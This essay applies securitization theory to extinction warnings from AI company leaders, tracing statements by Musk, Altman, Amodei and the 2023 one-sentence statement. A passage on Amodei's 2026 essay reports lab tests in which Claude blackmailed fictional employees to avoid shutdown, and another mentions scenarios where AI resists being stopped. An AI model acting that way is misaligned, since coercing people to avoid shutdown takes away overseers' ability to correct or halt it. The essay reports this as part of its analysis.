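# AI company leaders who warn of extinction: authority, credibility and influence

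## How an issue becomes a security threat

Several leaders of the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have said publicly that the technology could kill everyone on Earth, and they have continued to build it. In 2023, some of them signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Scholars of international relations use the word securitization for the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Researchers at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, known as the Copenhagen School, developed most of the theory in the late 1980s and the 1990s. They were thinking of governments and armies, and later of migration and the environment, and gave little attention to company executives. The theory still suits the AI case because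 it lets one examine four parts of a warning separately: the speaker, the thing in danger, the measures the speaker wants and the people who have to agree.

### Security as something people do

Most analysts had treated security as a condition, and tried to work out how safe a country was from attack. In the 1980s reformers wanted to add poverty, pollution and other problems to the list of dangers. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Ole Wæver argued that the reformers still assumed, like the people they were criticising, that security exists before anybody talks about it and that more of it is always better. He suggested studying instead what happens when somebody in power calls an issue a matter of security.

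Wæver's model was the speech act, the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that saying something can also be a way of doing it. A man who tells a friend "I promise to pay you back on Friday" makes the promise by saying so, and from then on he has an obligation. For Wæver, talk of security works the same way. A head of government who calls a development a threat to the nation's survival is claiming a special right to do whatever it takes to stop it.

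The number of people a danger kills does not determine whether it is treated as a security threat. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, gives the example of road accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorists do. Societies accept road deaths as a fact of life, but since September 2001 governments have used terrorism to justify war, mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

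*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which Wæver wrote with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde, sets out the standard version of the theory. In outline, a *securitizing actor*, usually someone in a position of authority, declares that something of value faces destruction. The threatened thing, called the *referent object*, is often the state, but it may be an economy, a national identity or an animal species, provided that people recognise its claim to survive. The actor says that normal procedures are inadequate and asks for *extraordinary measures*, meaning actions that people would not accept in ordinary politics. An *audience* then accepts or rejects the claim. Until the audience accepts it, the actor has only attempted securitization, which the theory calls a *securitizing move*. *Desecuritization* is the reverse process, in which an issue returns from emergency to ordinary political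 bargaining.

The book also describes *functional actors*, who affect the security politics of an issue without declaring the threat or being the thing in danger. Its example is a polluting company, which is important in environmental politics but would prefer that nobody spoke of threats. The head of a frontier AI company (one that trains models at or near the limit of current capability) does not fit neatly into this scheme, because they run the equivalent of the polluting company and also warn about the danger.

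### Acceptance and refusal

The audience is the least developed part of the original theory. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, criticizes the 1998 book for giving no clear test of when an audience has accepted a claim, and points out that there is often more than one audience. It cites a study by the political scientist Paul Roe of Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair never won over the public, but he won the vote in Parliament that he needed to go to war. Roe distinguishes between moral support and a formal mandate. The distinction matters for AI because a worried public cannot by itself license a model or halt a training run.

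Acceptance also comes in degrees. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, reports a scale that other researchers use to grade outcomes from overwhelming failure, through "precarious" and "conflicted" success, to overwhelming success. Most political claims presumably fall between these extremes.

Moves also fail outright, and the speaker loses some authority when they do. Wæver's example is Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades, the communist governments there had met unwelcome change by declaring it a danger to the survival of the system, backed by the threat of tanks. On his account, the ruling elites themselves lost conviction in 1989, and when the crisis came, nobody wanted to make the call to order. Early that year, before the collapse, Wæver had written that anyone who invokes security raises the stakes and risks some of their own authority. He later admitted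 that he had not drawn the obvious conclusion and that the events had surprised him.

### Truth and sincerity

According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, saying that an issue has become a security matter means that somebody's portrayal of it was persuasive. The danger itself may be real or imaginary. This frustrates some mainstream security scholars, who accuse the Copenhagen School of taking national security threats too lightly.

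The theory also doesn't address whether the speaker is sincere. Vuori argues that a speaker performs the act by saying the words, whatever the intentions behind them. A man who promises to pay a friend on Friday has made a promise even if he never meant to pay, and the friend can hold him to it. Likewise, an executive who warns of extinction without believing the warning has made a securitizing move, with whatever political effects follow. Sincerity still matters to listeners, though. Vuori notes that they assume it until they have a reason for doubt, and that once they have found a speaker to be insincere, they may assume insincerity the next time. Finding out whether AI executives believe their warnings, or whether the warnings are correct, requires other kinds of evidence.

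### When the referent object is humanity

In 1995 Wæver insisted that security refers to the state and dismissed "global security" as an unclear term. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) conceded that their school had concentrated on the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups become friends or enemies, and introduced the term *macrosecuritization* for security claims above that level. In a macrosecuritization, one overarching danger organises many smaller security claims around itself, as the Cold War did for half the world's governments. The referent object can be as large as humankind, and an extinction warning is a move of this sort. With no world government to accept the claim and act on it, the audience that decides is the most powerful states.

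Those states usually refuse. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar who died in 2023 just after completing his doctorate, tried to explain why in his dissertation, whose abstract appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. Leaders can describe a dangerous technology as a threat to humankind or a rival's possession of it as a threat to the nation. Sears found that when the national description prevails, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the technology, and the attempt to protect humanity fails. He argued that which description prevails depends on the stability of the balance of power, the beliefs of leaders, and the power and interests of the domestic actors who lobby the state. He studied only three cases: the control of atomic energy (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014. The convention did ban a whole class of weapons, so rivalry does not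 rule out agreement. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, agree that every such attempt on nuclear weapons and climate change has failed so far, but look for the reason in how claims about humanity's survival treat time. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses the history of the atomic bomb to show a problem of timing. People disagreed about how dangerous the bomb was when it was new, and by the time they agreed, so much had developed around it that getting rid of it was costly and difficult.

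### For and against declaring an emergency

The security label is attractive because it promises a fast response. Buzan, quoted by Wæver, thought national security had enormous power to mobilise people, and that the possible scale of environmental threats was an obvious reason to use the label for them. The label also gives an issue priority, because if a danger can bring down the whole political order, every other question depends on dealing with that danger first. Extinction fits this reasoning better than anything the Copenhagen School was writing about in the 1990s, and Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, follows it by proposing a security policy with the survival of humankind at its core. Some critics of the school similarly argue that the climate situation is so dire that only emergency treatment will release the necessary resources.

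Wæver thought that treating an issue as a security threat usually did more harm than good, and his slogan was "less security, more politics". Whoever declares an emergency escapes rules that bind everyone else, and he saw no easy way to stop those in charge from using this for their own purposes. A small group, often meeting in secret, makes decisions that would otherwise be debated in public, and people who object can look as if they are gambling with everyone's survival.

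He worked through the objections to treating the environment as a security issue, and some apply to AI better than others. The analyst Richard Moss pointed out that the centralised state bodies suited to repelling an army are poorly suited to most environmental problems. This objection is weaker for AI, because only a few companies can build frontier systems, and a state can find those companies and give them orders. Another objection was that environmental damage is mostly unintended, whereas security thinking developed around deliberate conflict between enemies. This hardly applies to AI, because in many extinction scenarios the AI would resist attempts to stop it, which makes it much more like a traditional enemy than a warming atmosphere is.

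The objection to environmental security that applies best to AI is about "us versus them" thinking. Daniel Deudney, another critic of environmental security, argued that national feeling is hard to separate from its history of war, and Wæver added that the habit of looking for threats abroad distracts people from their own part in the problem. A government that sees the danger of AI in a foreign competitor has less reason to look hard at what its own companies are making, and the same is true of a company that sees the danger in its rivals.

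In *Existential security*, a reply to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask who gets to define humanity and its interests. They fear that a "global security elite" will pursue its own aims in everybody's name. They also object to confusing threats, which are direct and looming, with risks, which are conditions that might lead to harm later. Because such conditions are everywhere, a government that responds to each with emergency powers will always have another reason to use them. Hobson and Corry's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading to surveillance of the whole planet. They were writing about academics and states, but their question about who defines humanity's interests is at least as awkward for an executive who speaks for humanity while answering to investors.

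Buzan saw value in calling the environment a security issue, but he leaned towards treating it as an economic one, so that producers and consumers would have to count environmental damage in their costs. For AI, the equivalent would be something like liability law, compulsory testing and insurance. Whether these would be enough depends on how large the danger is and how soon it might arrive, and securitization theory offers no way to estimate either.

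### Studies of AI as a security issue

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the theory to the United States by coding the language in 25 texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). Some government texts named an adversary and called for urgent action, while others, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, used the language of risk and regulation and proposed fairly conventional rules. The technical and scientific organisations usually presented AI as a danger to all of humanity that requires a coordinated global response. Two of the 25 texts did not treat AI as a security matter. The researchers favour the language of risk because they think it supports cooperation for longer. Their sample cannot show how common such language is, because they chose government documents that already discussed AI in connection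 with security, technological risk or emerging threats.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words cluster together in official texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. "Safety" was most closely associated with "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three use the same vocabulary to govern different things. That may be a little strong, since "health and safety" is a stock phrase in European product law, but the broader pattern is plausible, with the EU certifying products, the United States managing how systems perform and China looking after social order. If so, governments can all accept that AI is dangerous but mean different things by it.

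A third study, *Talking existential risk into being*, examines the extinction argument using the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's tests for honest communication rather than securitization theory. The tests are whether a claim is true, whether the speaker is truthful and whether it is right to make the claim, all questions that the Copenhagen School sets aside.

Company leaders barely appear in the two securitization studies. Guo and Zhang read only official documents, so the speakers they study are governments. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells have no category for companies. Their closest example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI until a few months before he published his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. They classify the essay under influential independent experts.

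## Who has the authority to declare a threat

Scholars of securitization have written a good deal about speakers outside government, though few had technology companies in mind. Much of this work tries to explain why only some people's warnings move governments.

### The speaker in the original theory

In their 1998 book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde listed three "facilitating conditions" that make a securitizing move more likely to succeed. First, the speaker has to follow the grammar of security, which means talking about survival and urgency. Second, the speaker needs a position of authority, so that the audience is likely to accept the claim. The third condition concerns the threat itself, and Wæver later explained it in terms of what people have historically found threatening. For example, tanks at a border are easier to present as a danger than a change in interest rates. Stritzel's *Towards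 a Theory of Securitization* (2007) quotes and critiques these conditions.

Extinction warnings meet the grammar condition almost by definition. They meet the threat condition less well, because decades of films have made hostile machines easy to picture but also easy to dismiss as fiction. The condition about the speaker's position is the hardest to judge.

Buzan and his co-authors described that position as the speaker's social capital, a term associated with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu for the standing and connections that make others take a person seriously. They expected most declarations to come from political leaders, governments and bureaucracies, and some from lobbyists and pressure groups. Critical Legal Thinking likewise gives governments as its example of the "powerful actors" who declare threats. Anyone can declare a threat, but by the 1998 book's definition a securitization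 succeeds only if emergency action follows and breaks established rules, and lobbyists can seldom order such action.

Juha Vuori dealt with this problem by asking what the speaker is trying to achieve. In a 2008 passage quoted in Rita Floyd's *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*, he wrote that people without official authority can use the language of security if they have enough social capital. One of their aims may be to put an issue on decision-makers' agenda. Their speech then works as a request for action to prevent the threat. Most extinction warnings from company leaders fit this description when they ask for government action, since only governments can license a competitor or sign a treaty.

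### Whether authority comes before the speech

Stritzel thinks the Copenhagen School gives two incompatible accounts of authority. One describes securitization as a social process in which speakers start with different amounts of power and audiences respond to them. The other draws heavily on the philosophers Jacques Derrida and Judith Butler. Butler argues that a speech act can create the authority it seems to require, so someone can become an authority on security by speaking as one.

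Stritzel holds that words have an effect only in a situation that gives them weight. He proposes looking at the force of the text describing the threat, the existing talk and imagery it draws on, and the speaker's "positional power", which is their ability to influence what other people believe. His example is organised crime in the United States, which officials built up into a national threat between the early 1950s and the late 1960s. Hollywood had already given the public an image of the gangster to fear, with his suit, Thompson gun and Italian accent. The Federal Bureau of Narcotics was the main actor presenting organised crime as a threat. For a long time it stayed in the background and relied on its greater control over the flow of information, while the Federal Bureau of Investigation was the more respected and visible speaker.

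The narcotics bureau is a useful comparison for AI because its power did not depend on speeches. A frontier AI company decides which internal test results to publish and which officials to brief, and outsiders often cannot run the same tests. Studying only its chief executive's public warnings would miss much of the company's influence over what governments believe.

Stritzel points out that the more one insists that certain people hold the power to define security, the harder it is to maintain that the audience holds it. Thierry Balzacq examined the audience's role in a 2005 article. According to Floyd, critics such as Balzacq argued that the Copenhagen School could not treat speech as effective simply because it is spoken and also require listeners to agree. Their criticism led other scholars to give the audience a larger role. If the audience matters that much, an executive's authority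 depends on who is listening, and may differ between a legislator, an investor and a machine-learning researcher.

Vuori defends the older reading, in which a warning can bind the speaker as a promise does, even if it persuades nobody. An executive who has said publicly that AI could kill everyone can hardly claim ignorance after an accident.

Butler's view suggests that a warning can be an attempt to gain standing, which the other accounts tend to miss. If the head of a software company with no record in national security speaks about the survival of the species and a legislature invites them to testify, they next speak as someone whom legislatures consult. Stritzel would reply that they were invited because they already ran an important company, and he would probably be right about the first invitation. Over several years the two views conflict less, because a speaker needs some standing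 to get a hearing and each hearing adds to it. AI executives had money, products and publicity before they warned of extinction, so they are a better test of whether people can carry authority from business into questions of survival than of whether speech alone can create authority.

### People who cannot give a warning

If a warning needs social capital, people without it cannot give one that counts. In *Can the subaltern securitize?*, Bertrand (2018) borrows the word "subaltern" from postcolonial studies, which uses it for people at the bottom of a political order whom those above them do not hear. She argues that securitization theory sets up a colonial relationship, in which certain voices go unheard while others try to speak for them. She also criticizes the theory's scholars, arguing that its reputation for being critical of power hides this exclusion and helps to justify it.

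Hobson and Corry's question about who defines humanity's interests still matters when the danger is extinction. Almost everybody would rather live, but people can share that wish and still disagree about how much risk is worth taking, for what benefits, and who should receive them. Anyone who ends a warning by asking for particular rules, or by arguing for building the technology carefully, has already taken a position on those questions.

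People also sometimes reject the protection they are offered. Floyd's example is the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Many people in the affected areas at first denied how deadly the disease was, and some attacked emergency workers carrying out burials. The emergency response went ahead anyway. Floyd thinks a state may have to override such objections because it owes its citizens protection under the social contract. A company has no such contract with the people it claims to be protecting, and they cannot vote out its chief executive.

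### Experts and companies that define the danger

Ministers seldom assess a technical danger by themselves. Floyd uses the term "epistemic community" for a body of experts who support or oppose a securitization based on their knowledge, and gives the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as an example. In politics, she writes, it matters that others *perceive* this knowledge as scientific and therefore objective. Citing Trine Villumsen Berling's work on science in securitization, she notes that scientific knowledge is not always objective. She also warns that the defence industry may lobby defence experts and present its own interests as neutral judgement.

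People can gain credibility by association with scientists. When academics sign a statement about extinction alongside executives, it is harder to dismiss as a commercial message. The executives' signatures also counter the objection that the warning comes only from people who don't build AI. A reader who sees only a long list of names may not notice which signatories know the subject, which have something to gain, and which fit both descriptions.

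A company's ordinary business can also earn it a reputation for judging danger. In *Marketing Security Matters*, Leander examined the website of Control Risks, a respectable firm that began in the 1970s, when kidnappers in South America were targeting business executives. The site presented security as one business risk among many, without fear-mongering, and its security consulting page showed a hand placing the last piece in a jigsaw puzzle. Leander thought this calm tone ought to make security easier to dispute, since businesses routinely argue about ordinary risks. She cites a Danish study in which companies often resisted their own security officers' requests for new measures.

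Leander nevertheless concluded that the marketing made the firm's view of danger harder to challenge. Control Risks told potential clients that they might be aware of security issues but "not be focusing on the right ones", which left the firm to decide which ones were right. It advertised its government clients and a training course accredited by a British public body. The Ministry of Defence would refund 80% of the cost of one course to people leaving the armed forces. The firm's advice came from changing teams and adjustable models, so a critic had no single person to argue with. Leander read one firm's website as it stood in April 2011. Her study is good evidence of how a company claims expertise, but not of how many people accepted the claim.

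Extinction warnings differ from this marketing because they are dramatic and come from named people whom others can contradict. A closer parallel is the technical document in which an AI company describes the dangers of its own models, chooses how to measure them and decides which precautions are enough. Such documents are dull, and many of the people who could check them work for the company or its competitors. Unlike Control Risks, which assesses kidnapping threats it did not create, an AI company builds the models whose dangers it describes.

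Governments' dependence on private judgement varies from field to field. In *Private Security beyond Private Military and Security Companies*, Bures and Carrapico introduce a set of studies of businesses that do security work without being security firms. They write that public bodies often still have the authority to set the rules in most kinds of critical infrastructure, but that in cyber security the state is often the weaker partner and relies on specialised companies to define how vulnerable it is and what to do about it. One of the studies, by Carrapico and Benjamin Farrand, traces how internet companies went from being subject to regulation to helping shape it.

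As in cyber security, much of the relevant knowledge about frontier AI comes from building and running the systems. A government can reduce its dependence on companies by hiring researchers and, if companies give it access, testing models itself. Bures and Carrapico also note that public agencies generally prefer to err on the side of caution while companies put profit first, so the two can disagree about precautions even when they agree about the facts.

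### Office, expertise, independence and control

A person who warns of a danger has authority if others accept their word that it exists or that it calls for certain measures. Four advantages can give a speaker this authority, but none guarantees it.

*Office* is a public position with legal powers. It allows a minister to order an inspection or propose a law, even if few people trust the minister's judgement. *Expertise* is knowledge of the danger. It gives people a reason to believe the speaker about the facts, but it does not give the speaker the right to choose a policy. *Independence* means having little to gain or lose from the answer. An independent person can still be ignorant, so independence is most valuable in somebody who also knows the subject. *Control* is the practical ability to stop, change or withhold the dangerous thing.

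The table compares four typical speakers, though individuals vary widely. The atomic scientist is someone who worked on the bomb during the Second World War and warned about it soon afterwards.

| Speaker | Office | Expertise | Independence | Control over the dangerous thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Yes | Mostly borrowed from advisers | Partial: few direct profits, but political interests | Indirect, through law and public money |
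| Atomic scientist | Usually none, though some advised governments | Yes, from building the weapon | Partial: no sales to protect, but a share in the work | Little once the weapon existed |
| Climate researcher | None | Yes, shared across a large field | Fairly high, though research needs funding | Almost none |
| AI chief executive | None in government | Some personal, much of it from staff | Low | High over the company's own models, low over rivals' |

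A climate researcher knows the subject and does not sell fossil fuels, but cannot close a power station. An AI executive can delay a model or decline to train it, but has a large financial interest in building it without delay. Listeners who want an impartial opinion will prefer the researcher, though the executive might be the better person to approach if they want someone to act.

Because executives control what their companies build, those who warn that a system may be catastrophic are also asked why they are building it. Climate researchers who fly to conferences face a milder version of this question, but no one thinks the climate depends on their flights. The executives can answer that stopping alone would leave the field to competitors. That may well be true, but if it is, they can do less about the danger than their position suggests.

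The executive's technical expertise also covers only part of what an extinction warning claims. Someone who knows how to train a model, or employs people who do, is well placed to judge what current systems can do and how they fail. Judging whether a future system would defeat human resistance, and whether governments would respond in time, involves forecasting, politics and military affairs as well as computer science. Nobody has a record of correct predictions about human extinction.

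Speakers can make up for some of these gaps. A minister can appoint a scientific adviser, and an executive can invite outside researchers to examine a model, which makes the company's judgement somewhat more independent. It is harder for an executive to make up for not holding public office, because only someone with the legal power to do so can make binding rules for other companies, however persuasive the executive is.

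### When an executive is a functional actor

The Copenhagen School would often class a business as a functional actor, as the example of the polluting company showed. An AI executive fits that category only some of the time.

Floyd examined what functional actors do in the 1998 book and found that other categories already covered most of it. She calls arms manufacturers, one of the book's examples, "securitization requesters" because they ask governments to treat something as a threat, sometimes to sell weapons and sometimes because they believe in the danger. Polluting companies are "threateners", her term for anyone at the source of a danger, including those who cause it unintentionally. Buzan told her in a 2018 email that he and his co-authors had pulled the term "functional actor" out of the air.

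Floyd kept the category for people who support or oppose a securitization on behalf of others once it is under way. They include newspapers, parliaments, foreign politicians, protesters and celebrities such as Al Gore, who used his fame to support the climate cause. They have to speak up to qualify, so an arms industry that matters to a country's exports but keeps quiet is, in her terms, a factor in the decision and not an actor.

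A chief executive who publicly declares that AI could end humanity and asks for exceptional measures is a securitizing actor under the 1998 definition, whatever else the company does. Floyd would probably call the same executive a requester if the measures depended on a government. The choice of label depends on whether one is interested in who first made the claim or who had the power to act on it.

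The executive's role may change once a government has taken up the issue. If the government proposes emergency limits on a foreign country's access to advanced chips and treats that country as the source of danger, an executive who speaks in favour is acting much like a functional actor. If the limits would instead apply to the executive's own company, an executive who objects is a threatener speaking on the company's behalf, because Floyd's functional actors are never the source of the threat. Floyd would count that executive as part of the audience, because she holds that securitizing speakers address both the people they promise to protect and those they warn off.

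A lot therefore depends on where people think the danger lies, and executives influence that. A warning about advanced AI in general covers the speaker's own products, while one about reckless competitors or a hostile state excludes them and lets the speaker appear to support security measures against somebody else.

Floyd's scheme is hard to apply to extinction, however. Her functional actors must not belong to the referent object, so if the referent object is humanity, a strict reading of her definition would leave no functional actors. She allows for some blurring in the case of parliaments, whose members represent a public that may itself be in danger. The sensible repair is to classify people by what they are doing on a particular occasion, so that a newspaper editor who comments on an AI emergency law can be a functional actor despite facing the same threat as everyone else.

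An AI executive who warns of a threat is still a source of it if the company's own models, or models it is working towards, could do the harm. Floyd's discussion of the economic sector allows one firm to be both a threatener and the body that carries out protective measures. An AI company may take on a further role by asking the state for emergency rules. Its chief executive is then, unusually, among the people the warning is addressed to.

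Because of that position, the executive can also act on the threat directly, which most requesters cannot do. In the earlier book *Security and the Environment*, Floyd argued that a securitization exists once the relevant agent changes its behaviour and justifies the change by the threat, whether or not an audience has accepted the claim. A company that halted a training run, citing the risk of extinction, would meet this test without any help from a government.

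Floyd also treats the measures taken against a declared threat as a clue to the speaker's intention. If the measures match the threat, she infers that the speaker meant to protect what they said was threatened. If they do not, she suspects that the speaker made the claim for their own benefit, such as continued funding or a reason to exist. Her main case is the Clinton administration, which described the environment as a national security issue from 1993 to 2000. She found that its actions did not match its rhetoric, and concluded that the administration had benefited more than the American people had.

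A mismatch between a speaker's words and actions is weaker evidence if the speaker tried to act and failed. A president may lack the votes in Congress, and an executive may fail to get competitors or governments to agree. The fairest comparison covers only what the speaker could have done alone, which for the head of an AI company includes deciding which models to train and release.

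## What AI company leaders have warned of

Between 2014 and 2026, AI company leaders' best-known warnings shifted from human extinction towards a broader set of harms, even as the leaders came to expect dangerous AI much sooner.

### Musk and Altman before OpenAI

On 24 October 2014, Elon Musk gave one of the first warnings to attract wide attention. He was running Tesla and SpaceX and had no AI company. When an audience member at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) conference asked him about AI, he replied that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, "it's probably that". He also compared AI developers to the man in a horror story who is sure he can control the demon he has summoned, according to the fuller quotation in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, published by CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. He was "increasingly inclined"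 to want some regulatory oversight, perhaps at the national and international level. He gave no mechanism, date or probability for the threat. The headline of Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) left out both the guess and the "probably", although the article quoted them.

Sam Altman made a longer case in two posts on his personal blog in 2015, when he was head of the start-up investor Y Combinator. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, a page on the internet forum LessWrong, reproduces both in full. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everybody.

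Altman argued that an AI could cause human extinction without hating people. He wrote that programs often reach the goals they are given in ways nobody predicted, and that most goals could make use of resources that humans are using. He compared this to people washing their hands without any ill will towards bacteria. He thought such a system was probably decades away, but warned against strong opinions on whether it would take ten years or a hundred. He gave no percentage, but wrote that the happy outcome, in which AI solves many of humanity's problems, was in his opinion "not the default case".

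In his second post, Altman called on every government to regulate the technology. He argued that the United States would need a new agency because the tech community no longer trusted the existing government. Under his proposal, companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, they would have to work on computers with no network connection, and a human would have to approve each new round of software self-improvement. Altman doubted that these rules would prevent anything except accidental errors. He was not worried that they would hand the lead to another country, because he thought American companies had a "huge head start". He thanked the people who had read drafts, especially Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

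In June 2015 Altman told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, Galef (2015) also quotes him as saying that he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research if he were President Obama. The first remark sounds like a joke, though it fits what he had written earlier that year. That December, he and Musk announced OpenAI.

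### The one-sentence statement of 2023

In May 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee at its invitation. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but turned the subject to employment by suggesting that Altman may have had the effect on jobs in mind. According to CNN (2023), Altman replied that government would have to do most of the work of softening the impact on jobs, and that he was optimistic about the jobs of the future. He also told the hearing that if the technology goes wrong "it can go quite wrong", a line that CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023) used for its headline. In DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*, he calls government intervention "critical".

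The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* came out two weeks later, on 30 May. Its single 22-word sentence says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed. They included the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, also signed, as did a member of Congress, a former United Nations disarmament chief, several Chinese professors and Bill Gates.

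Other parts of the industry did not sign. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an online announcement from the day of the release, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed "but notably not Meta". The trade publication CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or its AI partner Hugging Face. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *WIRED* the following month that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast.

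In the terms of securitization theory, the statement is an incomplete macrosecuritizing move. It names a threat to humanity's survival, but not how AI would cause extinction, when, or how likely this is, and the only measure it calls for is priority. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* from the organisers, the Center for AI Safety, goes a little further and calls for the level of effort that the world has put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. The organisers kept the statement short to show how many people took the most severe risks seriously. This also allowed people who feared a terrorist with an AI-designed virus to sign alongside people who feared the AI itself, without either group having to agree to stop building AI.

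That October, Hassabis told *The Guardian* that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change and could not afford the same delay. He named bioweapons and superintelligent systems as dangers, and proposed starting with an international expert panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a modest step given the urgency he described.

### Altman's testimony in 2025

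Altman's tone was already changing in 2023. Shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him that November, he told an interviewer that he did not think everyone would go extinct. His essay "The Intelligence Age", published in September 2024, specified only one drawback, disruption of the labour market.

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), he told senators that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant roughly human-level ability across many fields, would "create new risk areas", but he did not say what they were. He said the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude", provided that an American-led, democratic version of AI prevailed over an authoritarian one. He still spoke with urgency, saying that "the stakes could not be higher", but the danger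 he described was now to American leadership.

Altman's answers to questions were similar. According to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), he said that requiring developers to have their systems vetted before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, and that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The blogger Zvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, found that nobody at the hearing had mentioned existential risk, unless one counts a senator's joke about the Terminator. Zvi wants stronger rules and openly mocks the hearing, but Altman's prepared text supports his account. Altman also told the senators that he had changed his mind about regulation because, as he learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid of rules that go too far.

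In 2015 he thought superhuman AI was probably decades away and called it the greatest threat to human existence. By 2025 he was confident that AGI would arrive during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, and he gave its dangers two sentences. A nearer date would normally make a warning more urgent, though he may have come to think that the problem was easier than it had looked. "Superhuman AI" and "AGI" also do not mean quite the same thing.

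### Amodei's essay of January 2026

In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay on AI's benefits, "Machines of Loving Grace". In 2025 he warned of a lesser harm than extinction, predicting that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In January 2026 he published "The Adolescence of Technology", about 20,000 words on AI's dangers. He asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing around 2027, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and working much faster than humans can. He thinks AI equivalent to such a country might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer.

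He sorts the dangers into five groups. AI might act against people for reasons of its own, which he calls "autonomy risks". Terrorists or disturbed individuals might use it to kill on a large scale, most likely with a biological weapon. A government or company might use it to seize power. AI might also put huge numbers of people out of work and concentrate wealth. The last group covers indirect effects that nobody has foreseen.

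Extinction appears in the essay mostly as an example. An AI trained on human writing about morality might decide that people deserve to die for the way they treat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game where the aim is to eliminate the other players. Amodei also discusses "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules that existing life might be unable to break down. Scientists have warned that such organisms could, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth, and he fears that a sufficiently powerful AI could help somebody make them.

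He argues that AI training is so unpredictable that something dangerous could emerge in many ways. He cites laboratory tests in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed fictional employees to avoid being shut down, and says that models from other companies often did the same. He rejects the argument that AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity. He thinks people who make it mistake a tidy story about incentives for proof and underestimate how messy real systems are. He calls the danger "a real risk with a measurable probability" but gives no figure, and says humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

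Amodei's requests are much milder than his description of the danger. He writes that a competent official would probably describe the imagined country as the most serious national security threat in a century, "possibly ever". Yet he warns against the idea that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, because he expects it to provoke a backlash. He wants to start with laws that make companies disclose their tests and safety practices, such as those passed in California and New York, and add stricter rules if the evidence of danger grows. He also favours progressive taxation and limits on government surveillance. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the remedies were a better reason to read the essay than the warnings.

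Amodei's firmest demand is that democracies sell China no advanced chips, chip-making machines or data centres, which he thinks may be the most important single action available. He tries to address both of the fears that Sears set against each other, fear of the rival and fear of the technology. He hopes the chip ban will give democracies a few years' lead, which they can use to build more carefully. The weakness of this plan is that a government can accept the ban without taking more care.

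### From extinction to other harms

The table sets out the main statements by the parts that securitization theory distinguishes.

| Statement | Threat | Referent object | Deadline | Probability | Measure | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, October 2014 | AI in general | Humanity | None | None | Some national and international oversight | A conference at MIT |
| Altman's blog, 2015 | Superhuman AI indifferent to people | Humanity | Probably decades away | None, but a good outcome is not the default | Regulation, a new US agency, research money | Blog readers and governments |
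| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | Extinction, cause unstated | Humanity | None | None | Priority equal to pandemics and nuclear war | Unspecified |
| Altman's written testimony, May 2025 | "New risk areas"; authoritarian AI | American leadership, democratic values | AGI by January 2029 | None, but good far outweighs bad | More chips, energy and data centres | A Senate committee |
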